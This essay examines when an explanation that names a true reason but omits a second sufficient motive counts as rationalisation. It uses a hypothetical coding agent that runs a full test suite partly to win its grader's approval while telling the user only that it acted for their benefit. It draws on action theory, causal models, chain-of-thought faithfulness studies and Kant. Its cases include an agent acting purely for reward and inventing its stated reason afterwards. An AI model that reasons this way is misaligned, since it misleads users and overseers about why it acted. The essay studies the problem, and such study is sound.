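# When a true reason is only part of why an agent acted: overdetermined decisions and rationalisation

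## Two motives behind one choice

A decision is overdetermined when there were more motives for it than it needed. Someone takes a job because the work is useful and because the pay is good, and perhaps either reason would have been enough. People in this position often explain themselves by naming only one motive, and that motive may be real. Philosophers of action have long argued about such explanations. Courts rule on them when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful motive for a dismissal, and researchers who study language models now find them in the reasoning those models write out. It is hard to say whether an explanation is honest, honest but incomplete, or a rationalisation when it gives a true reason but omits a second motive that would have been enough on its own. "Rationalisation" here always means the fault of explaining or justifying oneself by reasons that misrepresent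 why one acted.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software for a user, has just changed a program that handles payments. A short set of tests would take a minute, and the full suite takes an hour. The agent runs the full suite and tells the user it did so because an undetected bug would harm them. It doesn't mention that it also expects its grader, the automated or human process that scores a model's output in training or testing, to reward the full run.

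The user's benefit is the stated reason, the one the agent gives for its action. An agent can give this reason in a message or in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. The grader's expected approval is the omitted motive, one that also influenced the action but is missing from the agent's explanation.

The example is invented, but models do reason about graders. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as some of their training went on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model must represent the grader in some way and be guided by its beliefs about it,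 so a model that merely happens to do what earns reward does not qualify. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike, so the choice of the full suite does not show which kind of model made it.

### Reasons for acting and reasons why

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the question each answers. A normative reason favours an action and helps make it right, whether or not anyone notices the reason. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason makes sense of what someone did, but it need not have favoured the action or figured in the agent's thinking.

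Shakespeare's Othello shows how they can differ. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains the killing. But she is innocent, so her infidelity cannot favour anything. The encyclopedia's example of a sugar tax is closer to the coding agent. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for a Chancellor to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may be motivated instead by the benefit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

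So an agent cannot defend its explanation by pointing out that a bug would have harmed the user. That shows the stated reason favoured running the full suite, but the dispute is about whether the agent ran it for that reason.

A reason can explain an action without being the agent's motive. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, sorts reasons by the role they play in a particular case, so a single fact can justify, motivate and explain, but often different facts play these roles. Fred may give a lot to charity because he is generous, but he doesn't see his own generosity as a reason to give. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but forgetting was not her reason for staying away. Similarly, if training had left the coding agent with a habit of running every available test, the habit would explain the run, but the agent would not be running the tests to get the grader's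 approval, and it would have no second motive to omit. In the cases below, expected approval is a motive and not just the origin of a habit.

Alvarez also points out that a "why" question can have several correct answers. If her tulips died in April, she can cite the unusually cold spring or her failure to bring them in, depending on what the person asking already knows. Every explanation leaves something out, so the agent is not at fault merely for not mentioning its grader. Any criticism of that omission has to rest on the role the omitted motive played in its choice.

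### Four versions of the decision

A small numerical model can show what the omitted motive did. Suppose the agent runs the full suite if total support reaches 10. This threshold represents the reasons against the run, mainly the lost hour. Expected approval always contributes 12, which is enough on its own. The versions differ in how much support the user's benefit contributes and in how that support arises.

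In Case 1 both motives operate, and their weights total 23. The user's benefit contributes 11 of that, and the agent would have given it the same weight with no grader in view.

In Case 2 the user's benefit contributes only 4, perhaps because the change was trivial and the agent thought a bug unlikely. The benefit is still part of why the agent acted, and it brings the total to 16, but it could not have reached the threshold on its own.

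In Case 3 the user's benefit again has a weight of 11 and again operates, but 8 of the 11 exist only because the wish for approval biased the agent's appraisal. Already inclined towards the full run, the agent dwelt on the worst bug it could think of and overestimated its likelihood. A fair appraisal of the same code would have given the user's benefit a weight of 3. The wish for approval is a motive with a weight of 12, and it also inflates the weight of the other motive. In this second role it resembles Fred's generosity, in that it explains the agent's appraisal but the agent does not treat it as evidence that bugs are likely.

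In Case 4 the user's benefit could have supplied 11, as in Case 1, but it plays no part in the decision. The agent runs the suite only for the approval, and thinks of the harm to the user afterwards, when it has to write an explanation. This is purely after-the-fact explanation, in contrast to the other three cases, where the stated reason contributed to the decision.

A motive is sufficient alone if it would have produced the action without the other motive. A but-for cause is a factor without which the action would not have happened. An action is overdetermined when more factors are present than it needs. In the strict form, two factors are each sufficient alone and both operate. In pre-emption, one factor produces the action, and another that would otherwise have produced it does not operate. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, takes this contrast from the philosopher David Lewis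 and illustrates it with vandals. If two rocks hit a window together and either would have broken it, the breaking is strictly overdetermined, as in Case 1. If the first vandal's throw keeps the second from throwing, the first rock alone breaks the window, even though the second would have broken it a moment later. Case 4 is like this second example.

Case 2 is overdetermined only in the loose sense. It resembles an example of J. L. Mackie's, which Schaffer quotes, where a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut but a somewhat lighter blow would have been enough. The extra 4 corresponds to the force beyond what was needed to flatten the chestnut.

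"Sufficient" also needs a limit, because no motive is sufficient for anything if the computer loses power. In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Verstein settles on a middle reading, in which a motive is sufficient if it would have led to the action without the other contributing motives and with the non-motive facts roughly unchanged. This reading also suits the coding agent.

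The closest published model to this one is Verstein's, which he built to compare the rules that different courts use. He sets the threshold for action at 1 and plots each person as a point, with the strength of one motive on each axis. In one of his examples, Doreen blocks an employee's promotion because the employee is brusque and because she is a woman, and either reason alone would have been enough. This is Case 1, whose figures become 1.1 and 1.2 on his scale when divided by 10. Charley has one motive above the threshold and another below it, as in Case 2. Verstein describes this as sole determination, although both motives are present. Felicia could overlook an employee's absences or his ethnicity, but not both together. None of the four cases matches hers, because approval, at 12, is always enough on its own.

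Cases 3 and 4 fit Verstein's scheme badly. He limits motives to reasons that the actor takes to be guiding, and sets aside the manager who sincerely dismisses someone for poor work but noticed the poor work more because of the employee's race. The inflated weight in Case 3 has the same structure. An idle reason would not count as a motive on his definition either, so Case 4 would presumably involve only one motive, with a false label.

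Verstein argues that mixed motives need two numbers, whereas earlier scholars had ranked them on a single scale from less to more discriminatory. Giving a single percentage for how much of a decision was "really about" reward has the same problem. In Case 2, the user's benefit makes up 4 of 16, a quarter of the support, and would not have been enough alone. If expected approval in Case 1 were raised to 33, the user's benefit would make up 11 of 44, also a quarter, but it would have been enough alone.

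The numbers are not meant to describe what goes on inside a person or a model. Verstein says the same of his numbers, and treats motives as adding up only for ease of exposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records similar doubts about the weights of normative reasons. According to several philosophers, these weights do not simply add, vary with context and sometimes cannot be compared. Additive strength is a simplifying assumption here too, but little depends on it. Expected approval reaches the threshold on its own, and to find out whether the user's benefit would have done so, one removes the approval and looks at what remains, which does not require adding 11 to 12. Addition would matter for someone like Felicia, or if the motives interfered with each other, for instance if the prospect of reward made the agent care less about the user. Case 3 already contains one such interference,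 in the other direction, so it is not enough to ask only what would have happened without the approval.

### Three questions

The cases can be compared by asking:

1. Would the agent have acted without the stated reason?
2. Would it have acted without the omitted motive, with the stated reason's weight held fixed?
3. Would it have acted without the omitted motive if it had formed that weight afresh?

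The table gives the answers and shows in brackets the support that would have remained. Its last column records something the questions don't cover.

| Case | Without the stated reason? | Without the omitted motive, weight held fixed? | Without the omitted motive, weight formed afresh? | Did the stated reason operate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: independent weight of 11 | Yes (12) | Yes (11) | Yes (11) | Yes |
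| 2: weight of 4 | Yes (12) | No (4) | No (4) | Yes |
| 3: weight of 11, of which 8 from bias | Yes (12) | Yes (11) | No (3) | Yes |
| 4: available weight of 11, idle | Yes (12) | Yes (11) | Yes (11) | No |

When another motive is enough to produce the choice, the agent would have acted the same way without the stated reason. "You would have done it anyway" is therefore true in every such case, which makes it a weak criticism. A critic who thinks it decisive must condemn both an agent with a strong, independent concern for the user and one that thought of the user only afterwards. Perhaps both deserve it, but the criticism doesn't distinguish between them.

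Removing the omitted motive can separate the cases, depending on what else is removed with it. If the weight of 11 is held fixed, the biased agent still runs the suite and looks just like the agent in Case 1. If the agent instead reappraises the code with no prospect of approval, the weight is only 3 and it settles for the short tests. Both results are correct, but the first concerns the reason as it stood at the moment of choice, and the second concerns where the reason got its strength.

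Cases 1 and 4 have identical answers to all three questions. No amount of asking what would have happened otherwise, in these terms, will distinguish an agent that acted partly for the user's sake from one that did not do so at all. The difference lies in what actually operated. The encyclopedia has a domestic version: I may hoover early both because I shall have no time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, or I may recognise both reasons and act on only one. Donald Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”, a paper of 1963, made this possibility famous. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, Davidson argued, without that having been the reason why they performed it. (Davidson also spoke of reasons as "rationalising" actions, with no hint of blame; that neutral idea, of making sense of an action by the agent's reasons for it, is here called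 reason explanation.)

A transcript will not settle these matters either, because the agent in Case 4 could write exactly the same sentence about the user as the agent in Case 1. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a paper on evaluating chains of thought, makes the parallel point that written reasoning can accompany an answer without having caused it, and that to learn whether the answer needed the reasoning, one has to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

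The agent might say in its defence that the approval was not a but-for cause of the run and that the user's benefit was sufficient alone. These claims are equivalent, so the second adds no support to the first. Let *r* be the weight of the stated reason, the user's benefit. The approval was not a but-for cause if the agent would still have acted without it. Without the approval, only *r* is left, so this claim is true exactly when *r* is at least 10. The user's benefit was sufficient alone if it would have produced the run without the approval, which is the same condition.

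The equivalence holds only if the agent has just two motives and the weight means the same thing in both claims. If the agent also had standing instructions to run every test, those instructions might have made the approval dispensable even though the user's benefit was still too weak to matter. In Case 3, both claims are true for the weight of 11 that the agent actually assigned and false for the weight of 3 that it would have assigned afresh, so an advocate who takes one claim from each reading is equivocating. Even when the two claims are equivalent and true, they do not show that the stated reason contributed, because they are also true of the idle reason in Case 4.

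### Faithful, complete and plausible

Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful if it matches the real process behind the action, complete if it names every factor that mattered, and plausible if it convinces its audience. The agent's message about the harm of bugs is plausible in all four cases. In Case 1 it seems faithful but incomplete, since the concern for the user was real and influenced the choice. In Case 4 it is unfaithful, and Cases 2 and 3 are harder to classify.

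In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat completeness as part of faithfulness rather than as a separate property. They hold that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, though it need not report every internal computation. They also consider some failures worse than others. In one of their examples, an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 partly with something like a lookup table but described only the carrying method taught in schools. Barez and colleagues treat unreported shortcuts of this kind as a failure of completeness and call the resulting explanation lossy, not false. They are harsher on a model that argues for an answer that a bias in the prompt actually produced.

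Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that incomplete reasoning should not be confused with unfaithful reasoning. A common test plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and marks the chain of thought as unfaithful if the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint. In their main experiments, this test marked at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. When they replaced the written reasoning in chains that had failed with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% in one, which suggests that the reasoning had influenced the answer. They attribute part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness.

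Their objection seems right, but hint tests are a limited guide to the coding agent. Zaman and Srivastava chose hints that pointed away from the model's original answer and counted only the questions on which the model switched, so the omitted hint was always a but-for cause. Their examples therefore resemble Cases 2 and 3, where the agent would have run only the short tests without the prospect of approval. In Case 1, the agent omits the approval, which made no difference to whether it ran the full suite. Whether this omission makes its explanation unfaithful in the stricter sense depends on whether the approval was "causally important". The but-for test is a poor guide to that, because by that test the user's benefit was not important either.

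## How a reason can contribute when another motive was enough

The simplest defence of the coding agent is that it told the user the truth. It gave the user's benefit as its reason for running the full test suite, and in Cases 1 to 3 the user's benefit did help cause the run. Someone who names a real cause of an action may leave a lot out, but has not misrepresented why the action happened, so the explanation is not a rationalisation. This defence needs an account of what it is to act because of a reason, and a way to tell whether a reason caused anything when another motive would have been enough without it.

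### Davidson's missing "because"

Before Davidson's 1963 paper, many philosophers denied that reasons were causes. They argued that a reason justifies an action and shows what the agent saw in it, whereas the cause of a landslide doesn't justify the landslide. Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, sets out Davidson's answer as two conditions. First, the agent must have an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Second, the attitude and belief must cause the action.

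Even in Case 4, the coding agent could meet the first condition by favouring whatever protects the user and believing that the full suite does so, but it does not meet the second. Davidson thought causation was the most natural way to distinguish a reason someone merely has from the reason they act on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes the view that reasons explain actions causally as the dominant position. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, shares this view but thinks Davidson's argument for it no longer works, because his opponents have found other ways to explain what it is to act because of a reason. In Capraru's example, Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet explains this by saying that Amelie intends, in making the trip, to meet Carol. The intention accompanies the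 action and shows which reason she acted on, whether or not it caused anything. Ginet claims this only for free actions and is willing to consider a causal account of the rest. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal instead to the purpose of the trip, and they don't think purpose reduces to causation.

Ginet's reply would make Case 2 easy. If the agent intended to protect the user as well as to win approval, it acted for both reasons, even though the user's benefit had a weight of only 4. Case 4 is easy too, since the agent had no such intention when it acted and only thought of the user later. But an agent that is going to run the suite anyway can simply add the intention to protect the user. On Ginet's account, that seems to be enough for it to have acted for the user's sake, even if the intention had no effect on what it did. A user who learned this would probably not feel that the agent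 had acted for their sake.

Capraru's own answer to Ginet is that people often do what they have reasons to do, which is easy to understand if reasons cause actions. Otherwise, it looks like a huge coincidence that people so often perform just the actions that will satisfy their desires. Wilson, responding to a related question, said it is simply a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective will not even try to act. Capraru doubts this because people sometimes seem to act absurdly, with no objective at all. Capraru claims only to have moved the burden of proof back to defenders of the non-causal view, not to have refuted it.

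The argument from coincidence is good evidence that reasons generally cause actions, but weaker evidence about an agent with two motives, because the general pattern could hold even if something other than causation determined which reason a particular agent acted on. Capraru calls the general claim "basic causalism" and the claim that causation determines which reason was operative "essential causalism". The defence of the coding agent depends on essential causalism. Capraru also suggests a test for Amelie: if she lost her reason to meet Carol, she would stay at home even though she could still meet Steve. This test works only if the wish to meet Steve would not then be enough to make her go out. It fails in Case 4 because, without the approval, the user's benefit, with its weight of 11, would motivate the action instead.

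A consideration can also cause an action without being a reason for which the agent acts. Suppose the thought of a bug harming the user reminds the agent that graders like careful work, and it runs the full suite purely to please the grader. The thought of the user caused the run, and without it the agent might have settled for the short tests, but protecting the user was not its reason. Philosophers call this a deviant or wayward causal chain. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to explain it as done for a reason. Moya proposes that the agent must act because it sees how the reason supports the action, just as someone who reasons well draws a conclusion because they see that the premises imply it. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, requires that the attitudes cause the action in a non-deviant way and make sense of it under the description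 in question.

So the defence should be that the agent named a consideration that moved it by seeming to favour the action. The weights in the four cases measure how strongly each consideration moved the agent in this way. A weight of 4 for the user's benefit means that the agent saw the harm a bug might do as a reason for the full run and was moved by it to that extent.

### Reasons that explain nothing

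Philosophers usually describe rationalisation in a way that fits this defence. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) write in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* that the typical account involves a difference between the justifications people offer for an action or attitude and what really explains it. They attribute this account to Robert Audi, among others, citing his *Rationalization and rationality* (1985). The agent in Case 4 fits the account because the reasons they offer do not explain what they did.

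The account applies less clearly to a reason that only partly explains an action. If a rationalisation is any explanation that falls short of the full one, nearly every everyday explanation is a rationalisation, including Alvarez's when she blames the cold spring for her dead tulips. If it is an explanation whose reasons explain nothing, the agent is not rationalising as long as the user's benefit explains even a little of the run. The defence of the agent relies on this second definition, which is the most lenient. Other definitions fall between the two, such as the one in Schwitzgebel's blog post *A theory of rationalization* (2015), which requires the causes of a belief to be "very different" from the grounds offered for it, so a partial match might or might not count as rationalisation.

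D'Cruz's *Rationalization as performative pretense* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that reading. On his account, the considerations people raise when they rationalise are essential to forming their conclusion, even though they know that those considerations don't establish it. His main example comes from the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to help his half-sisters, and plans to give them three thousand pounds. His wife offers him one excuse after another until he decides to give them almost nothing. Each excuse lowers the sum, so the excuses help to form his decision rather than justify one he has already made. If this is rationalisation, then people can rationalise with considerations that really do move them.

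D'Cruz is writing about how people form beliefs, and Dashwood is too ready to accept his own poor excuses. The agent in Case 1 has a good reason and gives it no more weight than it would if no grader were in view. So Dashwood's example doesn't show that this agent is rationalising, but it does show that "it was a real cause" cannot be a complete defence, because that defence would also clear Dashwood.

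### Causes that made no difference

Even on the lenient reading, the user's benefit has to be a cause, and the usual but-for test suggests that it wasn't. In Case 1 each motive was sufficient alone, so the agent would still have run the suite if only one had been missing, and by this test neither motive caused the run. Yet the agent would not have run the suite if both had been missing. The test goes wrong because it removes only one motive at a time, and the other is still sufficient.

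Engineers run into the same problem when they look for the causes of a crash. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car on a track with obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone were enough to reproduce the accident, but removing obstacle 3 did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough. They therefore look for both the smallest sets of obstacles that reproduce the crash by themselves and the smallest sets whose removal prevents it. In Case 1, each motive reproduces the run by itself, and only removing both prevents it.

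In their but-for test for beliefs, Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask whether you would have stayed about as confident if the justifications you gave had not been available to you. They treat a "yes" as a symptom of rationalisation but not as proof. A "yes" can't prove rationalisation for actions either, because the sincere agent in Case 1 would also have to say "yes".

J. L. Mackie's INUS condition was an early attempt to do better. The letters stand for an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A short circuit alone does not burn a house down, but together with flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler it does. Those other two factors would not have been enough without the short circuit. Other combinations could also have burned the house down, so this one was not necessary. In Case 1, the user's benefit is an INUS condition of the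 run. It is enough for the run when combined with a working computer and a threshold no higher than 11, and those two are not enough without it. Approval is an INUS condition for the same reason.

Mackie didn't think this was enough to make something a cause on a particular occasion. He also required that no other sufficient combination was present. Case 1 contains another, so on his full account neither motive individually caused the run. The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped that requirement. On his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element* of a *sufficient set* of conditions that were actually present. The user's benefit is a necessary element of one such set, along with the background conditions, and approval is a necessary element of another, so both motives in Case 1 are causes.

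The definitions of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations. With *r* for the weight of the stated reason, as before, and *a* for the weight of expected approval, the agent runs the full suite if

*r* + *a* ≥ 10.

To find out whether *r* = 11 was a cause, one imagines changing *r*, but one may also change or fix other variables first. Their 2005 definition lets the other variables take values that they did not actually have. Under some setting of those variables, the run must happen with *r* at its actual value and not happen with *r* at some other value. As a safeguard, with *r* at its actual value, the run must also happen if one makes only some of those changes to the other variables, and if one holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values. In Case 1, one sets *a* to 0. The agent then runs the suite if *r* is 11 but not if *r* is 0, so the user's benefit is a cause,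 and by the same reasoning so is approval.

Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter because it allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. With *a* fixed at 12, changing *r* does not change the outcome, so the user's benefit is not a cause by itself. But a combination of factors can be a cause if changing all of them prevents the outcome and no smaller combination passes the test. Setting both *r* and *a* to 0 prevents the run, but changing either alone does not, so the pair is a cause and each motive is part of it. This is probably good enough in the coding agent's case, since "the user's benefit was part of the cause" is close to what a defender wanted to say.

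The definitions give the same answers for Case 3 as for Case 1 if the weight of 11 is taken as given. They disagree about the user's benefit if the equations also include the bias, so that *r* is 11 when the agent expects approval and 3 when it doesn't. Under the 2005 definition, the user's benefit is still a cause, because one can set *a* to 0 while holding *r* at 11. Under the revised definition, however, removing approval now prevents the run on its own, because the total falls to 3. The pair is therefore no longer the smallest combination whose removal prevents the run, and the user's benefit is no longer part of the cause. So whether a reason inflated by another motive was even part of the cause can depend on which definition is used.

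### The puzzle of Case 2

In Case 2, the user's benefit (weight 4, compared with 12 for approval) was neither necessary nor sufficient for the run. It also fails the NESS test as stated, because it is not sufficient alone, and any set that includes approval is sufficient without it. Yaacov and colleagues' method would give the same result, because their model treats each obstacle as either present or absent. Approval would be the only member of both the smallest set that produces the run and the smallest set whose removal prevents it.

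Yet the user's benefit was one of the considerations that moved the agent toward running the full suite. The 2005 definition can count it as a cause if approval can have intermediate strengths. If *a* is set to 7, the total without the user's benefit is 7, and the agent runs only the short tests. With the benefit, the total is 11, and the agent runs the full suite. The agent still runs the full suite when *a* is returned to 12, so the safeguard is satisfied and the user's benefit is a cause. Any value of *a* from 6 up to but not including 10 gives the same result. If *a* can only be 0 or 12, no value in that range is available, and the user's benefit is not a cause under the definition.

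Under the 2015 definition, intermediate strengths don't help in the same way. Approval must stay at 12 while the user's benefit varies, so the run still happens. Nor can the user's benefit be part of a larger cause, because removing approval alone leaves 4, which is enough to prevent the run. The exception is when the agent always expects some credit for running more tests, so that *a* can fall to 7 but never below 6. Lowering approval to 7 then doesn't prevent the run, because 7 and 4 make 11. Preventing it requires both lowering approval and removing the user's benefit, so the user's benefit is part of the cause. Both definitions therefore make the answer depend on how weak approval might have been, though they differ in which possibilities matter.

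One may reasonably object that the honesty of the answer shouldn't depend on whether some other grader might have given less approval. The user asked why the agent ran the suite on this occasion, when the approval it expected was worth 12.

The best reply is that the intermediate values are a way of describing what happened. The total was 16 and the threshold was 10, so there were 6 units of support to spare. The user's benefit seems surplus only if we count all 12 units of approval first. We could equally count the 4 units from the user's benefit and only 6 units of approval, which also reaches the threshold. If approval can be split this way, the user's benefit passes the NESS test too, because it is a necessary element of that sufficient set. This is plainly the right way to count when two factories pollute a river, because the litres from one factory are no more surplus than the litres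 from the other.

Some motives may not divide into smaller amounts the way litres do. Expected approval seems to come in degrees, since a grader might reward the full run generously or only slightly. But an agent that runs the suite because it promised to has either made the promise or not, and it would be artificial to say that half of the promise contributed half of the motivation. If the other motive were a promise with a weight of 12, the case for treating the user's benefit, with its weight of 4, as a cause would be much weaker. Because approval can vary, the permissive answer seems better when approval is the other motive. The agent did weigh the user's benefit in favour of the run, and nothing blocked its influence.

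### Holding fixed what never operated

The equations for Case 4 need to include more than the 11 that the user's benefit could have supplied and the 12 that approval did supply. With only those two numbers, they would be the same as in Case 1 and would count the user's benefit as a cause, although it played no part in the decision.

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one, so neither Alice's gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But the bank never checked her credit. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check and change only her gender, she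 gets the loan, so her gender was the cause of the rejection.

The corresponding variable for the coding agent is the weight that the user's benefit actually added to the decision. In Case 4 this weight is 0, though it would have risen to 11 if the agent had expected no approval. If we hold it at 0 and remove the approval, the run does not happen, so approval was the cause. The user's benefit was not a cause on either definition, because it could affect the run only by adding weight to the decision, and it added none. The NESS test gives the same result if we exclude idle reasons from the set of conditions at work.

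The table shows whether the user's benefit was a cause of the run according to each test. Case 2 appears twice, and the rows for Cases 3 and 4 use the fuller equations, which include the bias and the weight that actually operated.

| Case | But-for | NESS | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
| 2, approval either 0 or 12 | No | No | No | No |
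| 2, approval anywhere from 0 to 12 | No | Only if one may split approval | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

These definitions give a precise sense in which Case 4 differs from Case 1, which a defender of the agent needs if its explanation is to be true in one and false in the other. But we can't use them to find out which reasons operated, because someone has to know that already to write the equations. Urbaniak and colleagues can be sure that Alice's credit was irrelevant because they stipulate the bank's procedure, but nobody has a comparable specification of the motives of a person or a language model.

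### Probability, timing and manner

A reason might also contribute by making an action more likely. Capraru notes that an action is generally more likely when the agent has the reasons that explain it than without them. Suppose that in Case 2 the agent expects approval worth 12 on nine occasions out of ten and worth only 7 on the tenth. With approval alone, the probability that the agent runs the full suite is 0.9. The user's benefit adds 4, which raises the probability to 1, and it seems natural to give the benefit some credit for that increase.

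However, an idle reason can raise the probability too. A spare generator makes it more likely that a hospital's lights will stay on tonight, but if the mains don't fail, the generator plays no part in keeping them on. Similarly, the user's benefit in Case 4 makes the agent more reliable in running the suite, because it would be a sufficient motive if approval were missing. That is useful to know for people who work with the agent, but it doesn't make "I did it because a bug would harm you" a true account of why the agent ran the suite.

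A reason can also affect how or when an agent acts. Asarnow describes someone who walks to the library to borrow a book and takes the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. The ice is a reason for their choice of side but not for the trip. The agent might likewise have run the full suite only for approval but tested the payment code first out of concern for the user. Or the extra weight of 4 might have led it to decide sooner. The user's benefit would then be a but-for cause of running the tests in that order or at that moment.

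Describing the action in more detail makes it too easy to rescue the agent's explanation, because with enough detail almost anything that affected an event becomes a but-for cause of that exact event. Two rocks that hit a window together leave a slightly different pattern of glass than one would have. The user who asks why the agent ran the full suite wants to know why it chose the hour-long run over the one-minute tests, and a reason for testing the payment code first doesn't answer that. Asarnow requires the reason to make sense of the action under the relevant description, which rules out this substitution. If concern for the user affected only the order of the tests, the agent should give it as the reason for the order.

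### How small a contribution is enough?

The view that a real cause makes an explanation true is strongest in Case 1, where either motive would have been enough on its own. If approval counts as a reason for the hour of tests, so does the user's benefit, and the agent tells the truth when it gives that reason. Anyone who says the user's benefit was not a reason, because approval would have been enough, has to say the same about approval, and then the agent ran the tests for no reason. On this view, the agent that rationalises in Case 4 is at fault for naming something that did not move it, not for failing to list everything that did.

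The trouble is that the same argument makes almost any contribution count as a cause, however small. Suppose the user's benefit in Case 2 has a weight of 0.1 instead of 4. If approval can take any value up to 12, the 0.1 would still tip the balance at some values, such as 9.95, so the user's benefit is still a cause on the 2005 definition. Very few agents are completely indifferent to the people their actions affect. A landlord who repairs a boiler to avoid a large fine probably also feels slightly sorry for his tenants, and on this view he can truthfully tell them that he did it because they were cold.

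When there are only two motives, Chockler and Halpern's formula for degree of responsibility can't be used to identify the smallest contributions and ignore them. As Urbaniak and colleagues report it, a factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on that factor. On the 2005 definition, the user's benefit in Case 1 scores a half, because one must change approval. If approval can take intermediate values, a weight of 4 also scores a half, and so does a weight of 0.1, because with two motives there is never more than one other variable to change.

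Urbaniak and colleagues' own method does better here because it averages over possible circumstances instead of looking for a single suitable one. They compare someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops one two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. Both started a fire, but the second fire depended on a fluke. A crude version for the coding agent treats all strengths of approval from 0 to 12 as equally likely and measures the share of that range in which the user's benefit decides the matter. That share is five-sixths if the benefit has a weight of 11, a third if it has a weight of 4, and less than a hundredth if it has a weight of 0.1. The exact fractions depend on the assumption of equal likelihood, which needs defending, but larger weights get larger shares, as one would expect.

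This gives up the simple claim that naming a real cause is enough, because we now have to decide how large the cause's contribution must be. Schwitzgebel and Ellis face the same question about bias. If bias makes someone only slightly more confident in a belief than they should be, they don't think it has shaped the reasoning enough for full rationalisation, and they see no sharp line between such cases and clear ones. That seems right, but if a trace of bias is too little to make an explanation a rationalisation, it is hard to hold that a trace of a good motive, such as the landlord's pity, is enough to keep it from being one.

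## Whether the stated reason would have been enough alone

A higher standard could rule out the landlord's faint pity by allowing a stated reason in an explanation only if that reason alone would have produced the action. Pity alone would not have got the boiler repaired, so the landlord can't tell his tenants that he did it because they were cold. In the two-motive model, the standard requires *r* to be at least 10. The coding agent can cite the user's benefit in Case 1, where its weight is 11, but not in Case 2, where its weight is 4. An employer makes a similar argument in court when it says its lawful reason would have led to the same decision anyway.

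Philosophers have examined this standard most closely in a debate about praise. Kant claims in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a dutiful action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. An action has moral worth, roughly, if the person deserves praise for doing it. Cases are difficult when people do the right thing partly from duty and partly because they want to or because it benefits them.

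### Kant's shopkeeper and the sympathetic helper

Kant's shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer the fair price because overcharging would be bad for business. The action is right, but Kant denies that it has moral worth. Simmons (1989) points out in *Kant on Moral Worth* that the same motive might lead the shopkeeper to cheat customers after cornering the market. Kant calls the agreement between such motives and duty "only very contingent and precarious", because these motives will sometimes produce right actions and sometimes wrong ones.

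In his second example, a sympathetic man helps other people because he enjoys it, and Kant denies that this has moral worth either. Then the man suffers a great sorrow and no longer feels anything for others, but he makes himself help them because it is his duty. According to Kant, his action has genuine moral worth only then. Friedrich Schiller mocked this view in verses that Simmons quotes. A man worries that he is not virtuous because he enjoys serving his friends, and is advised to despise them and then help them with aversion.

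Kant's example doesn't settle what he should say about overdetermined actions, because the man never has both sympathy and duty at once, with each strong enough to make him help. At first he has only sympathy, and later only duty.

### Henson's two models

Richard Henson tried to fill this gap in *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979). According to Banham's *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Henson asks what it means to say an action has moral worth, and when a person with several motives counts as acting from duty.

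He gives two possible answers to the first question. Moral worth might be like a battle citation, which honours someone for winning a significant fight against temptation. If sympathy or profit also favoured the right action, there was not much of a fight, so the action has moral worth only if duty won without their support. Or moral worth might be like a fitness report, which records that the person was in good moral condition when they acted, whether or not they had to fight temptation. On this model, it doesn't matter whether other motives made the action easier, as long as respect for duty was present and would have been enough on its own.

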